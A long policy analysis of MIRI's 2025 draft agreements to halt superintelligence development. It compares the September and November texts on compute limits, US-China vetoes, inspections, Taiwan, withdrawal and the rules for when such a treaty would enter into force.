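Miotti would have the United States ban superintelligence first and other countries follow. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, published two draft agreements in 2025, and the second would bring in the United States and China together. The first, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared in September alongside *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares. On 18 November, Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta published the second, a revised text, as an appendix to a longer report.

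Each draft has fifteen articles, which cover the same subjects in largely the same words. Both define superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". They differ mainly in who makes decisions after a state joins.

### What members would have to stop

Each party would have to prevent any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers could do runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP under monitoring, and smaller runs without permission. The upper limit was already below what frontier models used when MIRI chose it, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had taken about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. These duties would apply from the start, without waiting for a sign of danger.

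Companies could keep running models trained before the agreement took effect, but nobody could use more than 10²³ additional FLOP to train any such model further. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 existing models above the main limit in mid-2025. Developers had released many of them for anyone to download, so no government could have recalled those. Miotti and Wasil's 2023 draft is much stricter, banning the possession and use of models above the same limit.

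The exemption also lets developers keep whatever they build before the agreement starts, which rewards them for training as much as they can until then. If two governments expected a halt next year, both would have reason to spend this year training. A signatory's duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose might cover the most blatant cases of this, but it doesn't apply during negotiations.

MIRI could exempt existing models because, in August 2025, they did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues warned that once a model could substantially automate AI research, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would be more invasive. According to Amodei, this automation had begun a year later, so a government negotiating from these drafts today should expect the final agreement to impose stricter duties than the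 drafts do.

The drafts would also require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary*, a shorter account of the November text, compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Owners would keep their chips, though they might have to move a small cluster into a larger data centre and use it remotely.

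Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find. A hidden cluster of 1,000 could break the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in 12 days, but would need more than three years to train a model with a hundred times that much compute. Small hidden clusters could therefore break the limit quickly but not get far beyond it, unless somebody found much better training methods.

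Both drafts restrict research. The September draft covers any improvement in the methods for building frontier models, and all work on kinds of AI other than machine learning. In November MIRI narrowed this to research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the agreement harder to verify, and encouraged work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. Officials could interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. The September draft would also have let them monitor researchers' locations, but the November draft mentions only their employment.

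### From a world agency to a council of two

Under Article III of the September draft, every member state would have one vote in a Conference of the Parties. The conference would set the policy and budget of a new International Superintelligence Agency and elect ten members of a fifteen-seat Executive Council. The other five seats would belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France), but they would not have the veto they have there.

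This council would take most decisions by majority. Ten members could hold a vote, so six governments could approve a change to the training limit. For a majority of the full council, the United States would need five of the ten elected members even if Britain and France voted with it, and China would need six even with Russia's support. Neither country could be sure of stopping the others from raising the limit, lowering it or sending inspectors.

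In November MIRI removed the conference from the draft and replaced the fifteen-member council with a much smaller one. Under the new Article III, the council "initially consists of the United States of America and the People's Republic of China". Both would have to agree to anything the council did on its own initiative, and without agreement nothing would change. Either could also veto any decision of the Coalition Technical Body, the expert staff that would run the agreement day to day.

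| Question | September 2025 draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the council? | Five permanent and ten elected members | The United States and China at first |
| How does it decide? | Mostly by majority | By consensus |
| Who clears a monitored training run? | The agency, whose silence for 30 days counts as approval unless it asks for more time | American and Chinese inspectors, in writing |
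| Who can order an inspection of a suspected site? | A majority of the council | Both council members together |
| Who can amend the text? | All parties, with none objecting | The council alone |
| Who pays the regular budget? | All parties | The council members |

Other members would lose most of their say. They could send a representative to the division that classifies research, recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years. The council might also invite some of them to its debates. But they would have no vote, and an amendment would take effect as soon as the council agreed on it. Brazil, for instance, could join under one set of duties and later be bound by another that it had opposed. In return it would pay nothing towards the regular budget, which seems inadequate compensation.

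MIRI had considered a narrow agreement between the United States and China from the start. The notes on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website mention it as an alternative that would require each country to give up less autonomy. The September text was meant for a world in which many governments had already recognised the danger. Scher and colleagues instead start from the current distribution of power and argue that an agreement can adapt faster if fewer governments have to approve each change.

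The council could admit other powerful states, or states with leverage over part of the chip industry, as the Netherlands has through ASML. Each new member would also have a veto. If each member independently had a 90% chance of supporting a necessary change, a council of two would adopt it 81% of the time and a council of five 59%. MIRI now describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" American and Chinese.

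### What each rival could block

Article IV would require the United States and China to admit each other's inspectors to their laboratories. Before a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could start, one inspector from each country would have to be at the facility and approve the run in writing. Either inspector "may withhold approval or require modifications." The developer would have to show the technical body its training code and data, and could use only methods on an approved list.

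The same rule would apply in every member country, so a French company training a medium-sized model would need permission from both an American and a Chinese official. The technical body would also share what it learned about the run with both governments, whereas the September agency would have kept that information confidential unless it found a violation. Inspectors could not take data away, but they could remember what they had read. This could be a major drawback of membership for a country whose companies compete with American and Chinese ones. The technical body could exempt safe work such as medical technology, but either Washington or Beijing could veto the exemption.

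The arrangement is more balanced between the United States and China. If Chinese inspectors blocked American training runs for commercial reasons, American inspectors could quickly block Chinese ones, and that threat might keep both sides reasonable. During a serious trade dispute, though, retaliation might stop most medium-sized training in both countries, which would be expensive but wouldn't bring superintelligence any closer.

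The veto is more worrying when one rival suspects the other of cheating. A party could request a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site that the host must allow within 24 hours. But the council would have to approve it by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. MIRI took the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. On a natural reading of Article XI, the AI council also could not formally find either country in violation without that country's consent.

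Refusing an inspection would be weak evidence of a violation, since an innocent government might also turn inspectors away to protect military secrets. Scher and colleagues therefore rely heavily on what each side can find out for itself. Article X requires the United States and China to run their own verification, using their intelligence services, and requires the technical body to pass on everything it receives. Members would also have to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

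In the two-state example with a prize of 4, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds one in three. American and Chinese intelligence agencies might well have a better chance than that of detecting a large data centre, but unrecorded chips would be harder to find. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If the Chinese government failed to declare 10,000 of them, it could use them to exceed the training limit in 28 hours.

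A government that caught its rival cheating could refuse to approve the rival's monitored training runs, though this would be a mild penalty compared with what the rival might gain. It could also resume racing to build superintelligence. The vetoes don't prevent either response, so they may weaken enforcement between the United States and China less than they appear to. But because of them, a smaller member could not expect the council to punish either country on its behalf.

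The consensus rule can also preserve a limit that has become too loose. The technical body's director-general could tighten the training limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both council members approved it. A government that benefited from the old limit could restore it by voting no. The two rivals would also have to agree on a director-general, and if they failed, nobody could use the emergency power.

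The agreement would have no end date, and the same rule makes that safer for either rival to accept. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a multi-year record of solving the problems they face and there is a consensus that their methods work on superintelligence. Neither Washington nor Beijing could resume training under the agreement by declaring unilaterally that this had happened, though either could prolong the halt indefinitely.

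### The Taiwan arrangement

TSMC is in Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory and would be very unlikely to accept as a separate party to an agreement. MIRI proposes following Taiwan's approach to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan does not belong to that treaty, but it has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. It could issue a similar declaration about superintelligence and open its chip plants to routine and challenge inspections.

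The precedent suits the September draft better than the November one. The IAEA has a large membership, as the September draft's International Superintelligence Agency would have had. The November technical body answers only to the United States and China, so China, which claims Taiwan, would have a veto over how inspectors treated TSMC, Taiwan's most important company. The United States could use its own veto to protect TSMC from an unreasonable demand, but Taiwan would have no vote and would depend on the United States to do so.

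Taiwan's status also creates a practical problem for the text. Article VI normally forbids sales of chipmaking machines to "entities outside a Party State". If Taiwan counted as a non-party, ASML might have to stop supplying TSMC. If it counted as Chinese territory, Beijing would be responsible for regulating TSMC, which neither Taipei nor Washington would accept. Negotiators could write an exception, and the nuclear arrangement suggests that Beijing can accept careful wording on Taiwan's status. They would need to agree on the exception before the halt began, since almost the whole supply of new AI chips would depend on it.

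### What outsiders lose

Article I reserves for members any AI chips and means of making them that could lead to superintelligence if used without supervision. It denies these to outsiders "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". A member could keep its chips if it declared them under Article V and accepted continuous monitoring under Article VII. Scher and colleagues call this a positive incentive to join, because a member could make and own chips without fearing that other states would act against it.

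Under Article VI, members could normally buy AI chips from one another, while requests from outsiders would face a presumption of denial. Outsiders would also need the technical body's permission to buy other advanced chips, which the drafts define as those made with a 28-nanometre or finer process. Manufacturers have used 28-nanometre processes since about 2011, so the rule would cover the processors in many phones and ordinary computers. Outsiders could still rent monitored AI chips over the internet, though members might decide to end that too.

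The presumption in favour of chip sales could benefit China, because American export controls have restricted its access to the best AI chips. But the technical body must approve every transfer, and the United States could veto the approval. Chipmaking machines would be even harder to get, because any sale, even within a single member country, would need the agreement of both council members. China would need American consent to buy ASML's best machines, and Intel would need Chinese consent. Scher and colleagues propose this stricter rule because a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

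Members could also stop projects by force. Article XII allows "Protective Actions" against anyone, member or not, if there is credible evidence that they are trying to build superintelligence in breach of the rules. Except in emergencies, a state would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that, it could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them in a military strike. It would have to publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat had ended.

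A state could attack without the council's permission. The council would review the attack afterwards, but under the November rules the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. Every other member would promise not to treat a "measured" attack as a provocation. This promise matters most between the two rivals, since it would require the United States, at least on paper, not to retaliate if China destroyed an illegal American data centre, and it is hard to imagine an American government keeping it.

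An attack may also require less evidence than it appears to. Under a clause in the definitions, anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without permission is assumed to be trying to create superintelligence. DeepSeek-V3 exceeded the training limit threefold but was nowhere near superintelligence. A country outside the agreement could train a similar model for commercial purposes and, on a strict reading, become a possible target. The requirement that force be necessary and proportionate ought to prevent such an attack, but the state planning it would be the first to judge whether it met that requirement.

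Members would also have to make themselves easier to attack by gathering their chips in a few declared places. In September MIRI pointed to Iran, which had agreed in 2015 to keep its working centrifuges at Natanz and Fordow. Israeli and American forces struck both sites in June 2025. Scher and colleagues treat this vulnerability as an advantage, since a government that knows its data centres are easy to disable has less reason to break the agreement. But a government that doesn't trust the other members may decide not to tell them where its chips are.

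### The price of leaving

Under Article XV, a member may withdraw if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It must give 12 months' notice, compared with six in Miotti and Wasil's draft and three under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year it must place its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment under council-approved control or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, other states may still use Protective Actions against it. Scher and colleagues could not readily find earlier treaties with withdrawal terms this demanding.

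The withdrawal rule is a response to the example of North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on building nuclear weapons despite UN sanctions. A country with no large computing clusters or chip plants would find it much harder to leave an AI agreement and then build superintelligence. The rule therefore protects the states that stay and makes a halt more credible to a state deciding whether to join.

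But joining would also become much harder to reverse. The United States could not try the agreement for two years and then return to its former position, because it would have to surrender much of its AI industry when it left. If it left because China had cheated, it would give up its own chips while China kept its hidden ones, which an American government would be unlikely to do. While the United States and China were the only parties, either could instead rely on the Vienna Convention, which lets a state suspend or end a two-party treaty after a serious breach by the other side. Article XV would then mainly bind states that had no such justification or were too weak to use it.

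The draft is also unclear about what would happen if a council member left. If China gave notice, the council would have to approve where its chips went, and China could still veto that decision. After China left, the United States alone would govern the remaining members, but Article IV would still require a Chinese inspector at every monitored training run. The paper suggests stronger safeguards that are not in the draft, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's large clusters. These switches would work even if a departing government refused to cooperate, but both sides would have to trust that nobody else could use them.

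### No rule for joining

Neither draft contains a rule on ratification or entry into force. None of the fifteen articles explains how a state joins, how many must join before the duties begin, or whether the council may turn an applicant away. This is probably an omission rather than a policy. The notes on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website describe the text as an example and say its authors are "not well-versed in international law".

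Other provisions nevertheless depend on the missing entry-into-force date. Parties have 120 days from that date to register their large chip clusters and bring them into declared facilities, and the first review conference takes place after three years. Because the 120 days start at the same time for every country, one that joined in the second year would have missed the chip deadline before becoming a member. The drafters could solve this by counting from the day each state joined, as Miotti and Wasil do with their 30-day period.

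Even founding members might miss the deadline. In a separate appendix on finding chips, Scher and colleagues expect authorities to start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day and those of more than 100 by the hundredth day. They allow two years for the smallest covered clusters. A government that followed this timetable would breach Article V on day 121. The danger would be small because most of the world's computing power would already be monitored by then, but a suspicious rival might disagree.

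The Vienna Convention's default of unanimous consent would fill the main gap. This would work well for the November text if the United States and China negotiate alone, since neither would have to halt until the other had joined. The default is a poor fit for the September text, because any government that helped negotiate that text could delay it for all the others.

The November text could hardly work without the United States and China. Only they sit on the council, and both must approve any monitored training run before it can start. Two small states could bring Miotti and Wasil's treaty into force, but they could not operate the November agreement. It therefore requires both countries' participation in practice, though no clause makes this explicit. A sentence making entry into force depend on ratification by both would remove the doubt.

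MIRI also changed the title from "treaty" to "agreement". The name makes no difference in international law, but it could affect how the United States approves the text. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, while a president can conclude some other international agreements without that vote. Avoiding the vote might shorten the period in which both countries have accepted the text but neither has to stop, but it might also make withdrawal easier for the next president.

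### Six stages towards a halt

Appendix C of the November report describes six stages through which the world might reach the agreement and eventually leave it, rather than setting an entry rule.

| Stage | What the United States and China do | What other states do | Is the halt in force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Their leaders issue a joint declaration, and both start tracking chips | Hold first talks | No |
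| 2 | They exchange confidential reports each year and announce major training runs in advance | Begin voluntary disclosures | No |
| 3 | They negotiate limits and test ways to verify chip use | Make safety commitments and invest in shared research | No |
| 4 | They put the agreement into practice | Join the agreement | Yes |
| 5 | They direct resources towards making superintelligence safe | Take part in the same work | Yes |
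| 6 | They apply the solutions and allow superintelligence | Keep up safety and coordination | It gives way to supervised development |

The first declaration would include a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or election systems. It would build on a 2024 understanding between the two countries about AI and the control of nuclear weapons. In the second stage, each side would tell the other what its most consequential AI systems could do, what hardware they used and where its data centres were, but would not have to hand over the models.

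This order addresses a problem with Miotti and Wasil's treaty, under which states would halt before anyone had the power to inspect them. Here, inspectors would practise before the halt. If each of two states would prefer to halt as long as the other did (an assurance game), keeping their promises through three stages could reassure them. If each would gain by continuing whatever the other did (a prisoner's dilemma), they would need the inspection methods tested in the third stage, which could make a later halt enforceable.

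The stages, however, have no deadlines and no test for moving from one to the next. A government could sign the declaration, gain good publicity and stay in the first stage for years. It could also use the advance notices of the second stage to see how far ahead its rival was. Meanwhile, both countries would keep training larger models. The START I treaty, which MIRI cites as a precedent for inspections, took nine years of intermittent negotiation. If training methods improved threefold each year over a similar period, a run at the 10²⁴ limit would end up equivalent to one almost 20,000 times larger using the original methods, so negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit during the talks.

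MIRI seems divided about a gradual approach. In September its authors advised against smaller steps that only kept a later halt possible, because they thought the situation was already out of control. Scher and colleagues call their six stages a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, but their conclusion also presents the stages as a way forward while political support is lacking. These positions are compatible if the stages are a second choice for governments that refuse to halt now.

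Scher and colleagues write that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept a halt, and that the United States would lose its technological lead under the agreement. When the report appeared in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI on 15 July 2026, they still wrote in the abstract that "there does not yet exist the political will" for the agreement. They believe that leaders who understood the danger would act.

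In its 2026 summary, MIRI replies that political will is often missing "right up until it suddenly isn't", and that a near miss or a surge of public support could change governments' minds quickly. Such shifts do happen, and a finished draft would then save time. But the same argument applies to almost any unpopular proposal, so it gives little reason to expect this one to succeed. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was arguably such a near miss, but President Trump still rejected a slowdown that September.

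Scher and colleagues list steps that a government could take at once, without an agreement, to prepare for a halt. These include locating its AI chips, funding research on verification and not building secret data centres. None of them would slow down its companies. If the United States took these steps, it would be ready to prove its compliance on the first day of a halt, and China would have some evidence that the United States was serious before either country had to stop.

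## Whether the duties should wait until rivals have joined

MIRI's drafts contain no rule for when their duties begin, so anyone turning them into a working treaty would have to write one. The proposals suggest three possibilities. ControlAI and PauseAI want willing countries to act first and invite others to follow. The 2023 letter called for the leading developers to stop together, and the November MIRI draft could hardly work unless the United States and China both stopped. A treaty can also wait until a set number of countries have ratified it, as Miotti and Wasil's would, though theirs needs only two.

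A country that accepts the duties before its rivals join may lose its lead, but if every country waits, someone may build a dangerous system before the treaty takes effect.

### Acting first

A country that acts first can start as soon as its own legislature agrees, without other countries' consent. Waiting also carries risks. Scher and colleagues expect that delay would spread AI chips among more owners and might give governments time to build secret data centres. A single discovery could also make the planned limits obsolete. They cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

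The usual reply is that the country would be overtaken. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because slowing down more would let Chinese projects pull ahead. The strength of this reply depends on how long the lead is.

Scher and colleagues put China's lag behind the United States at around six months in late 2025. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four months to 14. Its data run only to December 2025, and some of the scores are very uncertain. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145, but its plausible range of 140 to 153 includes the 152 scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

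Measurements from 2026 give similar figures. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found two Chinese models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The British institute tested only hacking skills and warned that its result did not predict whether such models would match the latest jumps in American models' hacking skills. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its general index, but that figure compares open models with closed ones, regardless of country.

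Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones also depend on the test. AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro matched an American model released five months earlier on short hacking tasks, but did worse than one released seven months earlier on a simulated 32-step attack. CAISI, the American testing center, used a broader set of benchmarks and estimated that the model was about eight months behind.

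Comparing scores instead of dates can make the gap look much smaller. Stanford's AI Index found that only 2.7% separated the best American and Chinese models, Caixin Global (2026) reported. But a difference in scores does not convert directly into months. When the leading models all score close to the maximum, even a small difference may take a long time to close.

The gap may have grown since. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, an article in the trade publication Tom's Hardware, forecast that it could reach nine months. The article's reasons were that the United States had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and that American developers were making their models harder to copy. It also mentions an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months between two recent models, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5.

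MIRI's figure of six months has held up well, within a range of roughly four to nine. But all these figures measure how old an American model is when a Chinese one matches it, not how long a Chinese company would need to catch up if American companies stopped. They also cover mostly released models, and companies on both sides may have stronger unreleased ones.

### Slowing the leader and the follower

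Chinese developers progress faster because they can learn from the American companies ahead of them. They can train on the answers of American models (distillation) and adopt methods American companies have already shown to work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind without these advantages. An American slowdown would therefore slow China too, at least somewhat.

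The article applies this to two policies. Under the first, American companies keep building but delay the release of each new model by an extra six months. Chinese companies then have to wait longer for models to learn from, so the true gap might stay the same or even widen, but the most advanced work does not slow. The second policy slows that work by limiting the companies' computing power or their use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose a good part of its lead under this second policy, though probably not all of it, and concludes that the country could regulate without waiting for a deal with China.

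This is the strongest evidence for acting first, but it supports a slowdown, not a halt. If American companies stopped completely, their Chinese rivals could still learn from every model already released, and might well reach the American level in about the usual six or seven months. After that they would have nobody to follow and far fewer chips than the Americans, so their progress would probably slow. A long American pause would still give up the lead, but China might not move ahead nearly as fast as the United States had.

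It is also unclear whether a longer lead would make anyone more willing to go first. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and got no clear answer. Many of them wanted stricter export controls first, so that the United States could slow down more comfortably later. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, and concluded that "every month counts". Officials who think this way would want to protect each extra month, so they would never be ready to act first.

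Acting first is much easier to defend for countries with no lead to lose. Britain could license large training runs now without affecting the balance between the United States and China. Judging by these figures, the United States seems able to keep its lead through a short pause or a modest slowdown, but not through an open-ended halt without China.

### Starting together

If the United States and China stop on the same day, neither can overtake the other by waiting, and they don't need 191 other governments to agree first. The two countries have already joined one treaty together, the Paris climate agreement, on 3 September 2016, on the eve of a summit in Hangzhou. Joining was easier than halting an industry, since each country sets its own target under the agreement, but it shows that two rivals can arrange to be bound at the same time.

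The main objection is that two countries would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that the next developer would catch up in a couple of years, but the evidence for this is weaker than for their six-month estimate. In Epoch AI's table of scores, Mistral Medium 3, a French model from May 2025, scored 135, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 134 seven months earlier. But the low end of the French model's range is 125, which is roughly GPT-4's score from 26 months earlier. France may therefore have been well under a year behind, or more than two years.

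Even the shorter estimate leaves time to bring in other countries after the two rivals have started, but much less if the first year goes into arguing about inspections. A pact between two countries also depends on both governments being willing at the same time, and elections or a crisis over Taiwan could easily take one of them out of the talks. The other would then have to choose between acting first and continuing to race.

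A joint stop would also preserve the American lead, so China would be promising to stay six or seven months behind for as long as the halt lasted. The two governments could let Chinese companies train up to the American level before stopping, but the United States would then give up its lead.

### Waiting for a fixed membership

A fixed membership lets a government ratify early without taking on duties at once, and governments have tried several versions of the rule.

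| Treaty | Ratifications needed | Opened for signature | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 others | July 1968 | March 1970 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 44 named states | September 1996 | Not yet |
| Paris Agreement | 55 parties with 55% of emissions | April 2016 | November 2016 |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is still in force and has 191 parties by Scher and colleagues' count, could take effect only after three named powers and a good number of other states had joined. That rule is a weaker model for AI than it looks. The treaty required little of the three named states because it let them keep their nuclear weapons, whereas an AI treaty that named the United States and China would require the most of those two. The nuclear treaty also took effect without France and China, which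 already had nuclear weapons and joined only in 1992.

The test-ban treaty shows that requiring rivals to join first can itself provoke opposition. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 listed states ratify it, all of which had nuclear reactors and took part in the final talks. Britain, China and Russia wanted a long list so that India, Pakistan and Israel could not go on testing while the others stopped. India objected so strongly to being listed that it blocked agreement at the negotiating conference, and the other governments had to take the text to the UN General Assembly instead.

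The United States and China signed on the first day, but neither has ratified. The US Senate voted against the treaty in 1999. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted to match the American position. In 2025, 178 states had ratified, but nine of the 44 were missing, including these three. Under Article XIV, the states that have ratified can meet to discuss how to speed up ratification, but they cannot remove a state from the list.

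The treaty has been of some use in the meantime. The organisation preparing for it has built a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which detected every test that North Korea announced. No other country announced a nuclear test from 1999 to 2025. But nobody can demand an inspection of a suspected test site until the treaty is in force. An AI treaty that was not yet in force might similarly produce a good register of chips without giving anyone the right to visit a hidden data centre or requiring any company to stop training.

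A state can also demand concessions for ratifying a treaty that cannot take effect without it. The Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty before Paris, needed ratification by states with 55% of the industrialised countries' emissions. After the United States refused to ratify, the rest could not reach that figure without Russia. President Putin linked ratification to Russia's negotiations on joining the World Trade Organization, and Russia ratified in 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry. If an AI treaty needed ratification by 44 named states, each could ask for something similar, perhaps chips or relief from sanctions.

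The negotiators of the Paris climate agreement set the thresholds for it to take effect low enough that no single state could delay it. On the emissions list they used, China accounted for 20% and the United States for 18%, so the other states could have reached the required 55% without either of them. The agreement took effect less than seven months after it opened for signature. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, and the agreement is still in force.

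An entry rule applies only once. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a multilateral treaty does not normally end because its membership falls below the number needed to start it. This is good for a climate treaty, where each country's cuts help even if another leaves, but it would be a serious problem for an AI halt. If the United States joined a halt with China and left three years later, China would remain bound until it also withdrew. A government that wants lasting protection against stopping alone would need another clause that suspends the duties if a named state leaves.

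The Non-Proliferation Treaty took twenty months to enter into force after it opened for signature. The Paris Agreement took more than six, which was exceptionally quick. If the United States stopped training on the day a similar treaty opened, it would use up most of a seven-month lead on the Paris timetable. On the Non-Proliferation Treaty's timetable, the wait would be nearly three times as long as the lead. A leading state therefore has good reason to let its companies keep training until the treaty enters into force.

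### The odds under different rules

If each state were 99% likely to join and decided independently, PauseAI's call for all 193 UN members to join would have about a 14% chance of success. Proposals that require fewer states are more likely to succeed under the same assumptions, but much depends on the United States and China. The last column of the table assumes that these two rivals are each only 50% likely to ratify, while every other state remains 99% likely to do so.

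| Entry rule | Chance of starting if every state is at 99% | Chance if the United States and China are at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All 193 UN members | 14% | 4% |
| 44 named states, including both rivals | 64% | 16% |
| Three named states, including both rivals, and any 40 others | 97% | 25% |
| The United States and China | 98% | 25% |
| Any 40 states | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

A rule that requires both rivals to ratify can reach at most 25% in the last column, because that is the chance that both do (0.5 × 0.5). Requiring 42 other named states as well cuts the figure by about a third, even though each is nearly certain to join. Adding 40 unnamed states barely lowers it, since no particular one has to join. Drafters who want wide membership should therefore require a minimum number of states and name as few as possible.

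The rule in the last row has the same weakness as Miotti and Wasil's, although it looks best. Half the time, the treaty would include exactly one of the two rivals. It would include both only a quarter of the time, the same as under the stricter rules.

The example's least realistic assumption is that states decide independently. The United States and China would each decide partly by what it expected the other to do. If the United States is 50% likely to ratify and China is 90% likely to follow, the chance that both ratify is 45%. If China would see an American halt as an opportunity to overtake and is only 10% likely to follow, the chance falls to 5%. Rivals have made the same choice before, both in joining the Paris agreement and in staying out of the test ban. Smaller states also influence one another, and if one large power were urging its allies to refuse, the chance of all 193 joining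 would be practically zero.

The entry rule also affects how likely each state is to join. An American president may be much more willing to sign a treaty that cannot start without China, and the Chinese government may feel the same about the United States. If that assurance raised each government's chance of joining from 50% to 80%, and they still decided independently, the chance of both joining would rise from 25% to 64%. This is the best argument for naming the two rivals in the rule, but it doesn't extend to 42 more states whose absence neither rival fears.

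### Counting chips instead of states

A treaty could also adapt the Paris rule and start once its members hold a certain share of the world's AI computing power. The closest precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which needed 11 ratifications from parties responsible for two-thirds of the consumption of certain ozone-destroying chemicals to take effect. In The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, Nicolas Miailhe of the diplomacy organisation AI Safety Connect recommends the ozone treaties as a model for AI, because governments first agreed on definitions and a forum in 1985 and accepted binding limits two years later. He wants AI developers and governments likewise to begin with voluntary steps.

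The result for AI would be rather different, because one country has most of the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself.

With a threshold of 55%, as in the Paris Agreement, the United States would meet the requirement by itself. All the other countries together have only 28%, so any threshold above that makes American ratification necessary. Chinese ratification becomes necessary only above about 90%. A threshold of 60% or 80% would therefore allow the treaty to bind the United States while China stayed out, but not the reverse. The assurance an American government would want most is that it would not be bound unless China was too.

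Raising the threshold to 95% would require both rivals to join, but any group of countries with a little over 5% of the world's chips could then also block the treaty. Several middle-sized countries might have that much between them, and each would have some of the bargaining power that Russia had over Kyoto.

The shares are also hard to establish. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put China at 15% of the computing power in a dataset of 500 machines, and Miailhe was still using that figure in September 2026. 80,000 Hours gives the United States about 16 times China's computing power, but Epoch AI's shares imply about seven times. The two sources probably count different things. If the American share is 72% and the ratio is 16 to one, China has 4.5%, and a 95% threshold could be met without China.

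Smuggled chips add to the difficulty. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power. Beijing would be unlikely to confirm the figure, and Washington would probably insist on including it.

Governments would also have to decide which country each chip counts towards. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips by owner, so it assigns the chips OpenAI rents from Microsoft to Microsoft, and a Microsoft data centre in Europe would add to the American total. A treaty works mainly by territory, and a count by location would assign that data centre's chips to the European country that hosts them. Chinese companies have also rented chips elsewhere in Asia, which a count by location would leave out of China's total. The Paris negotiators avoided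 such arguments by fixing a list of emissions figures solely for this purpose, and an AI treaty could do the same with chips.

Even a perfect count of chips would be a poor guide to how soon a country could overtake a halted rival. China has about a tenth of the chips but is only about seven months behind. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and perhaps around 1% by 2028, if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. China might then matter less and less under a share rule while remaining the rival that Americans worry about. If the rule is meant to ensure that China takes part, it would be simpler to name China in it.

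### Letting each state decide whether to wait

The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America, let each state decide whether its duties would wait for others to join. By default, the treaty would take effect only when every state in the region had ratified it and the nuclear powers had accepted its protocols. But any state could waive those conditions for itself and be bound at once. Mexico did so straight away. Brazil ratified in 1968 but kept the conditions, and was not bound until it waived them in 1994. Cuba, the last state to join, ratified in 2002.

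With a similar clause in an AI treaty, Britain or Canada could start immediately, while the United States and China each ratified on the condition that the other was bound too. Once both had ratified, they would have to stop on the same day. Campaigners would not have to persuade the United States to go first, and no reluctant state could hold up the willing ones.

Governments could also bring the duties into force in stages. Registering chips, reporting large training runs and admitting inspectors could begin with any 40 members, since none of these would require a country to give up its lead, although inspectors might learn some secrets. Only the halt would wait for the United States and China to join. This would avoid one weakness of the test-ban treaty, whose inspections have to wait for the same 44 ratifications as the ban. Staging the duties would not make either rival more willing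 to ratify, and in Brazil's case the wait lasted 26 years.

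## How states that stay outside are drawn in or held back

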